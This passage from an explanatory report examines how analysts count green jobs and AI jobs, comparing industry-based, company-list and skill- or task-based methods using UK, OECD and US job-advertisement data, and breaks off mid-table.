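Advertisements reflect hiring rather than existing jobs, so they overrepresent jobs with high turnover. Suppose a region has 100 electricians at solar companies, who stay for one year on average, and 900 elsewhere, who stay for nine. Employers then need to replace about 100 in each group every year, so half the advertisements are for solar work, although only a tenth of the jobs are. Growing firms also advertise more than stable ones, so new industries tend to look larger than they are.

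Online advertisements cover some occupations much better than others. In the European data, information technology professionals account for 7.8% of advertisements but 2.2% of employment, while teachers account for 2.1% of advertisements and 5.2% of employment. Cleaners and farm workers are also scarce. Germany and France together supply more than half the advertisements, though they have less than a third of the jobs. Cass and colleagues correct for this by weighting each occupation within a country by its employment:

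green share = sum over all occupations of (occupation's share of employment × green share of its advertisements)

Weighting would matter even more for AI. If a tenth of advertisements for information technology professionals involved AI and no other advertisements did, the AI share would be 0.78% unweighted and 0.22% weighted.

Weighting can't correct for differences within an occupation. In the example of the solar electricians, half of all electricians would still count as green, because the formula assumes that the advertised jobs resemble the existing ones. Weighting also can't add jobs that employers fill without advertising. Small building firms often hire people they know, and a self-employed solar installer doesn't advertise his own job. If a steelworks trains its own engineers to cut emissions, it creates green work without posting a vacancy.

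## AI jobs defined by the company or industry

The main industry classifications, including the latest world and European editions (ISIC Rev. 5 and NACE Rev. 2.1), have no code for AI, so analysts can't count AI jobs by simply adding up the workers in one category. Instead, they draw up their own lists of AI companies, and the number of jobs they find depends heavily on which companies they include.

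### Why AI has no industry code

The next edition of the North American list, NAICS, is unlikely to have a code for AI either. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) describes the changes due in Canada in January 2027, which include new industries for solar and wind power, electric vehicle batteries and short-term rentals, but none for AI. Statistics Canada received a suggestion to review the codes for data centres and web hosting, partly because of AI, but put this off until the next revision because its research was only beginning. NAICS changes every five years, so a new code is unlikely before 2032.

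*Take Action*, a campaign page from the U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce, lists 48 industries that the U.S. government proposed to merge or split in 2027. They range from rice milling to city buses, but none covers software publishing, programming or data centres.

AI companies are hard to classify by industry partly because they do not all work in the same way. NAICS groups establishments with similar inputs, labour skills and production processes, as Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report, North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Canada 2027* explains. A company that sells a chatbot works much like any other software company. One that uses machine learning to discover drugs may run a laboratory, and one that makes warehouse robots needs a factory. A single code for all three would go against the way NAICS groups establishments.

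In *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (2026), Britain's Office for National Statistics says that economic statistics are not detailed enough to isolate the effect of AI. To get around this, it has picked out product categories relevant to AI and plans to build a separate account around them. The approach resembles the framework for environmental goods and services, but so far it is mostly a plan.

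### The high-tech precedent

BLS had a similar problem with high-tech industries, which also cut across the usual industry codes. In the early 1980s its economists tried three definitions. One used the share of scientists, engineers and other technology workers in an industry's workforce, another used research spending relative to sales, and the third combined the two. High-tech industries employed about 13% of American workers by the first definition and about 3% by the second.

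In 2005 Daniel Hecker, an economist at the bureau, classified industries as high-tech by their workforce, though he listed their products as another possible test. An industry qualified if technology workers' share of its staff was at least twice the average for the whole economy, which meant about 10%. In an industry that only just qualifies, about nine in ten workers do other work, but all of them count as high-tech employment. The rule combines the two methods, since it uses tasks to choose the industries and then labels everyone in them.

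Such a rule would work badly for AI. In Bone and colleagues' British data, AI skills were more than twice as common in advertisements for finance jobs as in job advertisements overall. If the same were true of employment, finance would count as an AI industry, and every bank teller would be classified as having an AI job.

### Lists of AI companies

Most analysts pick individual companies instead of whole industries, looking for signs that a company works on AI. Investment databases are good for finding start-ups that have raised money, but they often miss companies that live off their sales. Patents are better for finding manufacturers than software firms, many of which never patent what they write. Nearly every company has a website, but companies write their websites to attract customers and may exaggerate their work on AI.

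Two reasonable lists of AI companies can also differ. The Data City's *UK AI Industry RTIC*, a page from a firm that sells company data, describes two for the UK. The narrower list covers companies that actively develop and apply AI technologies. The broader one, which the firm created with the government, also includes companies that deploy, implement or maintain them. Someone who maintains AI systems for clients could therefore count as working in the AI sector under the broader list but not the narrower one.

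Company lists are becoming more common in official work. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Economic Statistics* (2026) uses one instead of industry codes to define the whole digital and technologies sector.

### The UK AI sector study

The British government has used a company list to count AI jobs since 2022. Its annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study* now covers the years up to 2025. The 2024 edition, published in 2025, found 5,862 AI companies with 86,139 full-time equivalent jobs, a third more jobs than the year before. A group led by the consultancy Perspective Economics prepared that edition.

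The researchers find companies by running language models on websites, news, social media and official sources, as the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes for the first edition. For 2024 they also used databases of investments, research grants and job advertisements. A company may therefore be listed partly because it advertises for machine-learning engineers. In that case, its workers' tasks help decide whether it belongs to the sector, as they did under the high-tech rule.

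A company must sell AI infrastructure, products or services to qualify. The study excludes adopters, which only use AI developed by others, but the UK government admits that adopters have become harder to distinguish from developers. A law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot is an adopter. If it builds a contract-drafting tool on top of the same chatbot and sells access to clients, it looks more like a developer.

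The study then divides the companies into two groups. Dedicated companies earn their money mainly from their own AI technology, and the study counts everyone who works for them. Diversified companies sell AI as part of a broader business, and the study uses web data from the company Glass.ai to estimate how many of their employees are involved in AI. For example, a dedicated start-up with 50 staff adds 50 jobs, including the office manager's. A software company with 1,000 staff, 50 of them in AI, also adds 50 jobs, presumably not including its office manager's.

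The total of 86,139 therefore combines two rules. About 36% of the jobs are in dedicated companies, where the study defines AI jobs purely by industry. The other 64% are in diversified companies, where the definition is closer to a task-based one, except that the employer must also sell AI.

For diversified companies, the British study reverses the BLS revenue rule for green jobs. It starts from the AI share of the staff and applies that share to revenue, so the software company above would have 5% of its revenue counted as AI revenue. Differences in how much labour each product needs therefore don't distort the job count, but the count depends on how well web data reveal what employees do.

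Almost all the growth in 2024 came from diversified companies. The 2023 job figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the study's percentages.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated companies | 2,204 | 3,292 |
| Jobs in dedicated companies | 30,300 | 30,700 |
| Diversified companies | 1,509 | 2,570 |
| AI-related jobs in diversified companies | 34,200 | 55,500 |

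Even allowing for rounding, dedicated companies added fewer than 700 of the 21,600 new jobs, although the number of these companies grew by half. The average diversified company had about 23 AI workers in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The total therefore rose mainly because the list of companies grew, not because the average company had more AI staff. The averages do hide some real hiring by well-established businesses. Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta, all in this group, contributed most to the increase in estimated revenue and employment.

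The list is also a poor guide to where people work. About 75% of the companies have their registered offices in London, the South East or the East of England, but a registered office is only a legal address. A company registered in London may have most of its engineers in Leeds. Industry codes for individual establishments, where a country has them, are better suited to regional counts.

### Sales, legal and office staff at AI developers

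Google DeepMind is one of the larger dedicated companies, so the study counts its lawyers, recruiters and policy staff along with its researchers. The reasons for including them are much the same as for the accountant at a wind-power firm. Anthropic and OpenAI each more than doubled their British staff in 2024, according to the UK government, and an estimate of what would happen if the two companies left the country should count all their staff there.

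Some of these jobs are also hard to separate from AI work. A salesperson may have to show a hospital what a model can and cannot do, and a lawyer may negotiate licences for training data. But most people in these jobs could not build an AI system. If half the staff at dedicated companies did no AI work, that would be about 15,300 people, or 18% of the whole sector's employment.

Counting only technical staff would still not give the number of people who build large AI models. The study tagged each company with the technologies it develops or applies. Only 3% of companies were tagged for developing large language models and 1% for frontier models, the most advanced kind, while 37% were tagged for advice on deploying AI and 16% for training people in AI skills. Many AI companies help customers use AI, and their consultants may know more about the customers' business than about how a model works.

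An employer can also be both green and AI-related. Limejump, which the study gives as an example of AI in business, uses machine learning to help balance the electricity grid. If Limejump is on both a list of green companies and a list of AI companies, its accountant's job counts as both a green job and an AI job, even though the accountant does neither kind of work.

### Machine-learning teams at banks, hospitals and retailers

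Suppose a bank employs 50 engineers who build a system to detect fraud. The bank uses the system but doesn't sell it, so it is not an AI company, and the engineers' jobs don't count as AI jobs. If the bank instead buys the system from a dedicated AI company with 50 staff, all 50 jobs at that company count, including the receptionist's. The jobs of a hospital team that builds a model to predict admissions don't count either, because the hospital is not an AI company.

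Judging by the British advertisements, the study leaves out many people like these. That is arguably not an error if the aim is to measure businesses that depend on selling AI. The fraud team would probably keep its jobs if the market for AI products collapsed, because the bank would still have to stop fraud.

The boundary is especially awkward for companies that both use AI and sell it. London Stock Exchange Group is on the list because it offers analytics tools that use AI. Amazon, which is also a large retailer, is on the list too. The estimate of its AI staff may include engineers who improve product recommendations in its own shop, but engineers who do the same job for a supermarket are not counted.

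Reorganising a company can change which workers are counted as having AI jobs. If the bank transfers its fraud team to a subsidiary that sells the system to other banks, the subsidiary may count as a dedicated AI company. If it does, the total rises by 50, plus any office staff the subsidiary employs.

### Contractors who label training data

Many AI models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs in which someone has marked every pedestrian. A count based on company lists includes these labellers only if their employer is on the list, regardless of whether labelling itself qualifies as AI work.

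A company that only prepares training data could qualify as dedicated, in which case all its staff would count. An outsourcing firm that labels data and also runs call centres would be diversified, so the count would depend on how many of its staff appear from web data to be involved in AI. Labellers tend to be hard to find this way, since their job titles may not mention AI and few company websites list them. The study probably misses freelancers paid a few pence per picture, because it counts employees. A British count also excludes labellers in Kenya or India, even when they work only for British developers.

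If AI jobs are defined by company, an AI developer that dismisses 100 labellers and sends the same photographs to freelancers would reduce the number of AI jobs by 100. The same problem arises when a recycling firm outsources its accounting, but labelling contributes directly to the product.

### Builders and technicians of data centres

The study's 2024 edition added data centres to its categories of AI infrastructure, partly to support the government's AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for building data centres. Policy needs can justify collecting figures, but this one had little to do with whether data centre workers do AI work.

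Most data centre workers do much the same job whatever the computers are used for. A technician replaces a failed server in the same way whether it was training a model or storing photographs, and a security guard's work doesn't depend on it either. If the operator is a dedicated AI company, both workers count as having AI jobs. If it also hosts ordinary websites, someone has to decide how many of the technicians are "involved in AI", although they all look after all the servers. Dividing the staff by the share of computing used for AI would produce fractional jobs, and the count could change every time a customer switched workloads.

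Data centres probably had little effect on how many people dedicated AI companies employed in 2024. Infrastructure providers made up less than 1% of these companies, and total employment at them all hardly grew.

Infrastructure projects matter much more in figures for jobs that AI is expected to create. The UK government reports 51 AI-related investments from abroad in 2024, worth more than £15 billion and expected to create more than 6,500 jobs. Most of the money was for infrastructure projects by Amazon, Google, the cloud company CoreWeave, and two data-centre operators, Vantage and Virtus.

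Even if most of the investment goes to data centres, most of the jobs may be elsewhere. The average investment is about £2.3 million per job, and data centres probably cost more because they are full of expensive equipment and need few people to run them. If they account for £12 billion of the £15 billion, they would supply 4,000 of the 6,500 jobs (62%) at £3 million per job, but only 2,000 (31%) at £6 million per job. Anyone who quotes the 6,500 as a number of AI jobs should therefore ask how many are for technicians and guards.

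The 86,139 total covers people already at work, so it excludes the expected jobs. If all 6,500 are created and the study counts them, they will add about 7.5% to the total.

Builders are harder to classify. A construction firm that pours the concrete for a data centre doesn't sell AI, so a count of jobs at AI companies leaves out its workers. An investor's estimate of the jobs a project will create may still include them. That makes sense for a council that wants to know how much work the project will bring, but the builders' jobs on the site end when the building is finished, while the technicians' jobs begin. Adding the two together therefore probably gives a higher number than will ever work there at one time.

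### Relabelled companies

A company can also be counted in the AI sector because it describes itself differently. The 2024 study added 165 large companies, partly because they had started to offer AI services and partly because they mentioned AI more often when describing their products. The UK government says the growth in revenue "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling", for example from data analytics to AI. AI-related revenue at diversified companies almost doubled in a year, from £9.7 billion to £19 billion, while at dedicated companies it rose by only 9%.

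A company's count of AI jobs can rise when only the wording on its website changes. A hypothetical company has 200 staff, 60 of whom build statistical models that forecast sales for shops, and neither the staff nor their work changes over three years. In the first year its website offers "data analytics", and the company is not on the list. In the second year the website offers "AI forecasting" as one of several products, so the researchers classify the company as diversified and count 60 AI jobs. In the third year the website describes the whole business as an AI platform, so they classify the company as dedicated and count all 200 staff.

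If the forecasting models were AI to begin with, the first count missed 60 people who did AI work, and the new website corrected the mistake. If the models were ordinary statistics, the second count wrongly included those 60 people. The growth between the two years is false in both cases, so relabelling distorts trends more than it distorts a single year's total.

The researchers applied stricter criteria in 2024 because so many companies had begun to mention AI in their marketing, and they collected more text about each company to check what it sold. The stricter approach should exclude some companies that have changed only their marketing. It also makes the years harder to compare, since a company that qualified in 2023 might have failed the 2024 test. The researchers still consider their headline figures comparable.

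The 2,116 companies that have been on the list from the start provide some evidence of real growth. Their estimated AI revenue rose from £9.2 billion in 2022 to £15.4 billion in 2024. That rise is almost half of the sector's increase, and newly listed companies cannot explain it. Relabelling within these companies could still explain at least part of it. The study assigns revenue to AI according to the estimated number of AI staff, so a diversified company's AI revenue may rise when its data analysts start calling themselves AI engineers. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years and ask each one, as BLS did in its survey of green practices, how its employees spend their time.

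## AI jobs defined by skills and tasks

A task-based count of AI jobs includes the engineer on a bank's fraud team and leaves out the receptionist at an AI company. For most other workers, the classification depends on whether "AI jobs" means jobs that require the skills to build AI systems or jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. In 2019, only about one worker in 300 in OECD countries had the skills to build AI systems. Two to three years later, about a third of job advertisements in ten of those countries were for highly exposed occupations.

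### Builders, supporters, users and exposed workers

Four groups of workers have some claim to the label.

| Group | Connection to AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | Develop, adapt or maintain AI systems | Engineer at a bank who trains a model to detect fraud |
| Supporters | Do work that AI systems depend on, without building them | Freelancer who marks pedestrians in photographs |
| Users | Use AI tools to do some other job | Copywriter who drafts with a chatbot |
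| Exposed workers | Have tasks that AI could perform or change | Budget analyst who has never used AI |

The groups overlap, so adding their sizes would count some people several times. For example, an engineer at an AI company may train models, use AI to write code, and belong to an occupation highly exposed to AI.

Supporters are the easiest group to miss. A labeller needs patience rather than knowledge of machine learning, and one who freelances through an app may never answer a job advertisement. People who build and run data centres are supporters too. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that advertisements for data-centre jobs on SEEK, an Australian job site, rose by 78.7% in the year to October 2026, while advertisements that mention AI skills rose by 72.6%. Many of these data-centre jobs are presumably for electricians and technicians,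 so a search for AI skills would not find them.

The OECD's *The human behind the machine* (2023) defines AI skills as those needed to develop, maintain and adapt AI systems, and excludes those needed to work alongside them. In July 2026 the OECD instead described AI skills as those needed to develop AI systems or make "advanced use" of them. A marketing analyst who links several chatbots together to write reports might count as having AI skills under the newer wording but not the older one.

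According to the OECD, LinkedIn, the professional networking site, sorts AI skills into "AI engineering" and "AI literacy", with no overlap. It counts members as AI talent if they list at least two engineering skills or have ever had an AI job. This leaves out a copywriter who lists only AI literacy skills, but it relies on what members say about themselves and includes people who left AI work years ago.

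### How the OECD estimates the AI workforce

*The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) limits the OECD's main estimate of the AI workforce to people with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems, whether or not they are building AI now. The estimate includes someone who knows machine learning but currently writes payroll programs, because an employer could hire that person to build AI.

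Labour force surveys don't ask about these skills, so Green and Lamby estimate them from Lightcast's job advertisements. They use a list of AI skills compiled by Alekseeva and co-authors, which includes "Machine Learning", "Natural Language Processing" and "Neural Networks". An advertisement counts if it asks for at least one skill on the list. For each occupation, they calculate:

AI intensity = advertisements that ask for an AI skill ÷ all advertisements for the occupation

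They then multiply each intensity by the number of people employed in the occupation and add up the results:

AI workforce = sum over all occupations of (AI intensity × number of workers)

Here is the calculation for an invented region with 100,000 workers.

| Occupation | Advertisements | With an AI skill | AI intensity | Workers | AI workforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | 200 | 10 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
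| Sales managers | 100 | 1 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 95,000 | 95 |
| **Total** | **2,300** | **13** | | **100,000** | **225** |

AI skills appear in 0.57% of the advertisements, but AI workers make up only 0.23% of employment, because developers have a much larger share of advertisements than of jobs. The last occupation row is a weak point because 95 AI workers, or 42% of the total, are inferred from just two advertisements, perhaps from companies that mentioned machine learning in passing.

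The real estimates have some of the same problem. Green and Lamby note that their average gives weight to most occupations, even those with little role in developing AI. They say this partly explains why only about two-thirds of the estimated AI workforce has a degree or similar qualification, compared with over three-quarters in the ten occupations with the highest intensities.

One of those ten is animal producers, a group of livestock farmers that ranks above life scientists and engineers. Lightcast finds few advertisements for farm work, and those it finds are disproportionately for jobs that require AI skills. The method applies their high AI intensity to every livestock farmer in the labour force survey, which probably adds many false positives.

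### American intensities for every country

Green and Lamby calculate the intensities from American job advertisements only and apply them to all the countries in their study, because the skill list is in English and they doubted how well Lightcast's data represented some European countries. They convert the American occupation codes to ISCO with a crosswalk weighted by employment, which avoids the worst errors of simple averages.

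Because the main estimate uses the same intensities for every country, the results can differ only with each country's mix of occupations. Finland has the second-highest estimate, after the United Kingdom, because many Finns work in occupations for which American employers often want AI skills. What Finnish employers want may be very different. In a separate test, Green and Lamby used a statistical classifier that learns which other skills tend to appear alongside "Machine Learning". It labelled about 0.7% of American advertisements as AI jobs but only 0.1% of Finnish ones, the lowest share among seven countries. The Finnish data may be poor, but the contrast is a good reason not to rank countries by the main estimate.

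Comparisons over time have a similar flaw. Green and Lamby find that the AI workforce grew mainly because AI-skill intensities rose within occupations, not because more people worked in technical ones. Those intensities come from US data, so the estimate for Greece grew mostly because American employers asked for AI skills more often.

To estimate that 35% of the AI workforce are women, Green and Lamby also assume the same intensity for men and women in each occupation. The figure therefore reflects the share of women in the occupations where AI workers are found, which may differ from their share among AI workers. If an occupation has 1,000 men, 1,000 women and an intensity of 5%, the method gives 50 male and 50 female AI workers, even if 90 of the 100 are men.

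### The estimate for 2019

Green and Lamby put the AI workforce at 0.34% of employment on average in 2019, up from 0.07% in 2011. It ranged from about 0.2% in Greece to just under 0.5% in the United Kingdom. Even in the two occupations with the highest AI intensity, only about one in 20 job advertisements asked for AI skills (5.2% for mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians, and 4.9% for software and application developers).

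Green and Lamby consider 0.34% an upper bound, mainly because American employers seem to want AI skills more than employers elsewhere. The usual biases of online job advertisements probably raise the estimate further, on balance. The largest uncertainty is whether people already in a job have the skills that employers ask of new recruits, which Green and Lamby say nobody has verified.

The 0.34% estimate describes the labour market in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but the OECD still relies on it. In July 2026 the OECD said that about 1% of the workforce had AI skills, and its *AI and skills*, from the same year, says that fewer than 1% of workers need advanced AI skills. Both cite Green and Lamby, so the difference between 0.34% and 1% should not be read as growth since 2019. In a country with 30 million workers, 0.34% means 102,000 AI workers, while 1% would mean 300,000.

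The OECD also repeats the statement in Green and Lamby's summary that the share almost tripled in less than a decade. In their detailed figures, it rose nearly fivefold, from 0.07% to 0.34%.

### Under 1% of vacancies need AI skills, but a third are highly exposed

The OECD's *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (2023) found that AI vacancies made up less than 1% of all job postings between 2019 and 2022. According to the report, their share grew by 33% on average over the period, but did not grow in Austria or Sweden.

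*Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (Green, 2024) reports that about a third of vacancies in ten OECD countries in 2021 and 2022 were in occupations with high exposure to AI, ranging from 31% in Austria to 45% in the United Kingdom. The British figure may be too high because Lightcast's data contain too many professional jobs.

The two results are compatible because Green counted workers exposed to AI, such as budget analysts and actuaries, rather than people who build it. He writes that most exposed workers will need no specialised AI skills. According to the OECD's *Bridging the AI skills gap*, only about 1% of highly exposed vacancies require such skills, or roughly one in 300 of all vacancies.

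Green used an exposure measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans. They took records of progress in AI applications between 2010 and 2015 and asked a crowd of online participants how closely each application was related to the abilities that O\*NET lists for occupations. From the answers they calculated a raw score for each of more than 700 occupations, then put the scores on a common scale:

exposure = (occupation's raw score − average raw score) ÷ standard deviation of raw scores

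The standard deviation measures how spread out the raw scores are. Green classifies exposure scores of at least 1 as high. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners have the highest score, 1.53, and budget analysts have 1.50. Dancers have the lowest, −2.67.

This scale is relative, so it can't show whether AI is affecting more jobs than before. If AI progress doubled every raw score, the average and standard deviation would double too, so every occupation would keep the same exposure score and about a third of vacancies would still have high exposure. That share can rise only if employers advertise a larger proportion of jobs in the most exposed occupations.

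The old data on AI progress seem to matter little, since Green reports that an updated version for generative AI gives almost the same ranking. But a different method can change the ranking considerably. In 2026 the OECD published a measure that compares what AI systems can do in nine areas with what each occupation requires. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds that AI is closest to matching the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from matching those of work that needs interpersonal understanding and contextual judgement. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support came closest. Genetic counsellors would probably rank much lower on this measure than on the one Green used, because they have to explain test results to worried families.

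Like greenness scores, both measures give each occupation a single score, so a budget analyst whose department has automated half the work gets the same score as one who does everything by hand.

### Advertisements in 2025 and 2026

More recent vacancy figures are well above 1%, at least in the United States. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses Lightcast's data to count postings that require AI skills. Stanford University's annual AI Index also uses Lightcast's data, and Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* reports its result. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searches the site's advertisements for a broader set of keywords.

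| Count | Period | What the advertisement must contain | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Index, reported by Interview Query | 2025 | At least one skill on Lightcast's AI list | 2.5% |
| PwC | 2025 | An AI skill | 2.8% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | End of 2025 | "AI" or a related keyword | 4.2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | End of February 2026 | "AI" or a related skill | Nearly 5% |

PwC and the AI Index give different shares for the same country and year, even though both use Lightcast data. PwC also reports a 66% rise in the number of AI postings in 2025, while Interview Query reports a 55% increase. Both are hard to check against the 2024 figure. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* puts the American share at 1.8% in 2024, and a rise from 1.8% to 2.5% is only 39%. The 55% may refer to the number of postings rather than their share, or Lightcast may have recalculated the 2024 figure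 with a new list of AI skills. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* explains that the list changes every year and includes skills in AI ethics and governance.

None of these figures counts only the jobs that involve building AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that roughly a quarter of the advertisements that mentioned AI gave little idea of how the worker would use it. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) gives the example of companies that describe themselves as "AI-first". If a quarter of Indeed's 4.2% were this vague, about 3% of advertisements would mention AI more specifically, and many of those would still be for people who use AI rather than build it.

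Evidence from Singapore supports the same conclusion. The country's Skills and Workforce Development Agency examined more than 300,000 job postings a year, and most of those that mentioned AI were not for technology roles, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). A few of these jobs may support AI development, for example by selling AI, but a training college that treated them all as demand for AI engineers would train far too many engineers.

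### Other rules for the same advertisements

The choice of rule for identifying AI jobs already affected the results before generative AI. Green and Lamby applied several published rules to the same American job advertisements from 2019, so differences in the data can't explain why the results varied.

| Rule | Share of US advertisements, 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Gehlhaus and Mutis: every advertisement in selected occupations | 11.48% |
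| Squicciarini and Nachtigall's list: one skill | 1.38% |
| Alekseeva and co-authors' list: one skill | 0.78% |
| Acemoglu and co-authors' list: one skill | 0.73% |
| Squicciarini and Nachtigall's list: two skills | 0.40% |

Two of the lists give almost the same result, which is mild evidence that experts agreed on the core AI skills of the time. The number of skills a job must match has a larger effect. Requiring two skills from Squicciarini and Nachtigall's list instead of one removes 71% of the jobs. Their own rule is even stricter because it requires the two skills to come from different categories, such as methods and applications.

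The 11.48% comes from a much broader definition by Gehlhaus and Mutis, who wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. They worked out how teams develop AI products, searched O\*NET for occupations whose titles, activities and tasks matched AI keywords, and checked the results by hand. They then counted everyone in the selected occupations, including software developers who have never trained a model.

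Green and Lamby call this the potential AI workforce, meaning people who could work on AI. Counting them is reasonable if a government wants to know how quickly AI companies could expand. But the total is a poor measure of how many people build AI now, since it is almost 15 times the figure from Alekseeva and co-authors' list.

Babina and co-authors avoid a fixed list by measuring how closely each skill is related to AI. In outline, their method works like this:

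skill's AI score = advertisements that list the skill and a core AI skill ÷ all advertisements that list the skill

advertisement's AI score = average score of the skills it lists

An advertisement for an engineer might list a deep-learning software package (0.80), Python (0.15) and cloud computing (0.10), for an average score of 0.35. One for a copywriter might list ChatGPT (0.20), copywriting (0.01), social media (0.01) and editing (0), for an average of 0.055. With a cut-off of 0.1, only the engineer's job counts as an AI job. A passing mention of AI is less likely to get a job mislabelled than under the one-match rule, because the other skills lower the average.

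The dilution can also exclude jobs that involve building AI. If the engineer's advertisement also listed ten ordinary skills with a score of 0, such as teamwork and report writing, the average would fall to 0.08 and the job would no longer count as an AI job. Green and Lamby call the decision rule ad hoc, though it resembles the classifier they tried.

### When engineers and copywriters both use AI

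All of these rules date from a time when employers who mentioned AI in a job advertisement usually wanted someone to build it. That is no longer a safe assumption, because AI does a growing share of routine office work and writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the growth in AI mentions in job postings between mid-2020 and early 2022 to techniques such as machine learning, mostly in data and computer science jobs. Demand for those jobs then fell. The overall share of postings mentioning AI began rising again in mid-2023 because of newer skills in generative AI. The share therefore covers mostly AI builders in the first years and a mix of builders and users later.

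Employers now often name particular tools. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in SEEK's job advertisements rose by 274% in one quarter of 2026, and mentions of Google's Gemini by 156%. An employer who names Claude may want someone to build a product with it, or a lawyer who can use it to summarise contracts.

By contrast, a fixed list of older techniques can miss newer AI jobs. Lightcast added a group of skills called "Agentic AI", for software that takes actions by itself, to the list it uses for the 2026 AI Index. According to Interview Query, these skills appeared in roughly 90,000 American postings in 2025, up more than 280% in a year. Alekseeva and co-authors' list predates them, so it would miss a posting for an engineer who builds AI agents unless the posting also mentioned an older skill such as machine learning.

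The table shows how three kinds of rule would treat some typical workers, if the aim is to count builders.

| Worker and advertisement | Fixed list of older techniques | Any mention of AI | Everyone in technical occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank engineer; asks for machine learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Engineer who builds AI agents; asks only for "agentic AI" | **Missed** | Counted | Counted |
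| Payroll software developer; asks for experience with Claude | Left out | **Wrongly counted** | **Wrongly counted** |
| Copywriter; asks for ChatGPT | Left out | **Wrongly counted** | Left out |
| Budget analyst; no mention of AI | Left out | Left out | Left out |

A developer who spends all day directing an AI system to write payroll software is the hardest case, because the work relies on AI but the product isn't an AI system. Counting this work as building AI would eventually make almost every software developer an AI worker, and the category would stop being useful.

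Updating the list every year, as Lightcast does, would capture the engineer who builds agents, but it would also capture users, because companies that only use agents ask for agentic skills too. Someone must then judge each new term, and that judgement may not last. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* reports that postings mentioning "ChatGPT" and "Chatbot" fell over the year. Employers may have moved on to other products, or they may have stopped mentioning chatbots because they expect everyone to use them, just as few job advertisements for accountants now mention email skills.

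Babina and co-authors' rule handles new techniques better. If advertisements that require agentic AI often require machine learning too, agentic AI gets a high score without anyone adding it to a list. But the rule depends on its core terms being skills that only people who build AI need. If those terms include the general phrase "artificial intelligence", every advertisement for a copywriter who can use artificial intelligence raises the score of copywriting, and eventually advertisements for copywriters pass the cut-off even if they don't mention AI.

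A deeper problem with Green and Lamby's definition is that it counts people who *could* develop AI systems. In 2019 that required years of training. Now an accountant with no programming experience can ask an AI agent to build a model that predicts late payments, and may get one that works. The accountant has arguably developed an AI system without any of the listed skills. A large part of the workforce could do the same, so researchers should probably count people as builders only if developing or maintaining AI systems is a main part of their job. Job advertisements rarely state this clearly, so researchers would have to ask employers.

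### AI in occupation classifications

A separate occupation code for AI builders would let statistical offices count them in ordinary labour force surveys, but Green and Lamby found no occupation that identified AI workers. ISCO groups statisticians, some of whom build AI, with actuaries who manage pension funds. The current American classification, from 2018, has codes for data scientists and for computer and information research scientists, but none for machine-learning engineers. The data scientist code comes closest, though some data scientists analyse survey results and never build an AI system.

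The next American edition is due in 2028, like the new ISCO, and could add such a code. The code would exclude people who only use AI fairly well, because a copywriter who drafts with a chatbot would still be classified as a copywriter, but it would cover only some of the people who build AI. The advertisements for AI skills that Green and Lamby studied were spread across software developers, database specialists, electrical engineers and managers, and many people in those jobs would keep their old codes. A hospital physicist who spends half the week building a model to read scans would probably still be classified as a physicist.

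A new occupation code would also break the historical series. If 10,000 software developers were reclassified as machine-learning engineers, the first survey to use the new code would show 10,000 new AI jobs and 10,000 fewer developers, although nobody had changed jobs. Statistical offices would need to code one year's workers under both the old and new classifications to separate this effect from real growth.

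## How far the counts differ, and which question each one answers

Suppose a region has 1,000 workers. Clean-energy firms employ 100 of them, of whom 40 do green tasks and 60 do other work, such as bookkeeping. Another 60 workers do green tasks for other employers. The industry-based and task-based counts are both 100 green jobs, or 10% of employment, but only 40 people are included in both.

How many of these labels are wrong depends on what the count is meant to cover.

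| Jobs the count should cover | Correct total | Errors of the industry-based count | Errors of the task-based count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs at clean-energy firms | 100 | None | 60 false positives, 60 false negatives |
| Jobs with green tasks | 100 | 60 false positives, 60 false negatives | None |
| Jobs that meet either test | 160 | 60 false negatives | 60 false negatives |

Using either method to answer the other's question mislabels 120 people, and 60% of the jobs counted as green don't qualify. The total is still right because the 60 people wrongly included offset the 60 wrongly left out. Adding the industry and task counts doesn't fix the problem, since the sum of 200 counts 40 people twice.

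Hiring by a single employer can also end the agreement between the totals. If the region's steelworks hires 30 people to cut its emissions, the task-based count rises to 130 and the industry-based count stays at 100.

### American estimates from 0.7% to 19.4%

Published estimates seldom agree even on the total. Apostel and Barslund reviewed dozens of them and attribute some of the disagreement to weak data, but they think much of it comes from researchers' choices about what to count. One choice is scope, the range of products, tasks or occupations that qualify. Another is the threshold, which determines how green a job must be and whether it then counts as a whole job or a fraction of one. A third is method, which is whether the researcher looks at the employer or at the work.

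*Characterising green employment* (Bowen, Kuralbayeva and Tipoe, 2018) gives the highest well-known American figure. The table lists it with four lower figures from earlier in the debate.

| Count of US green jobs | Share of jobs | Main difference from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLS survey of duties, 2011 | 0.7% | |
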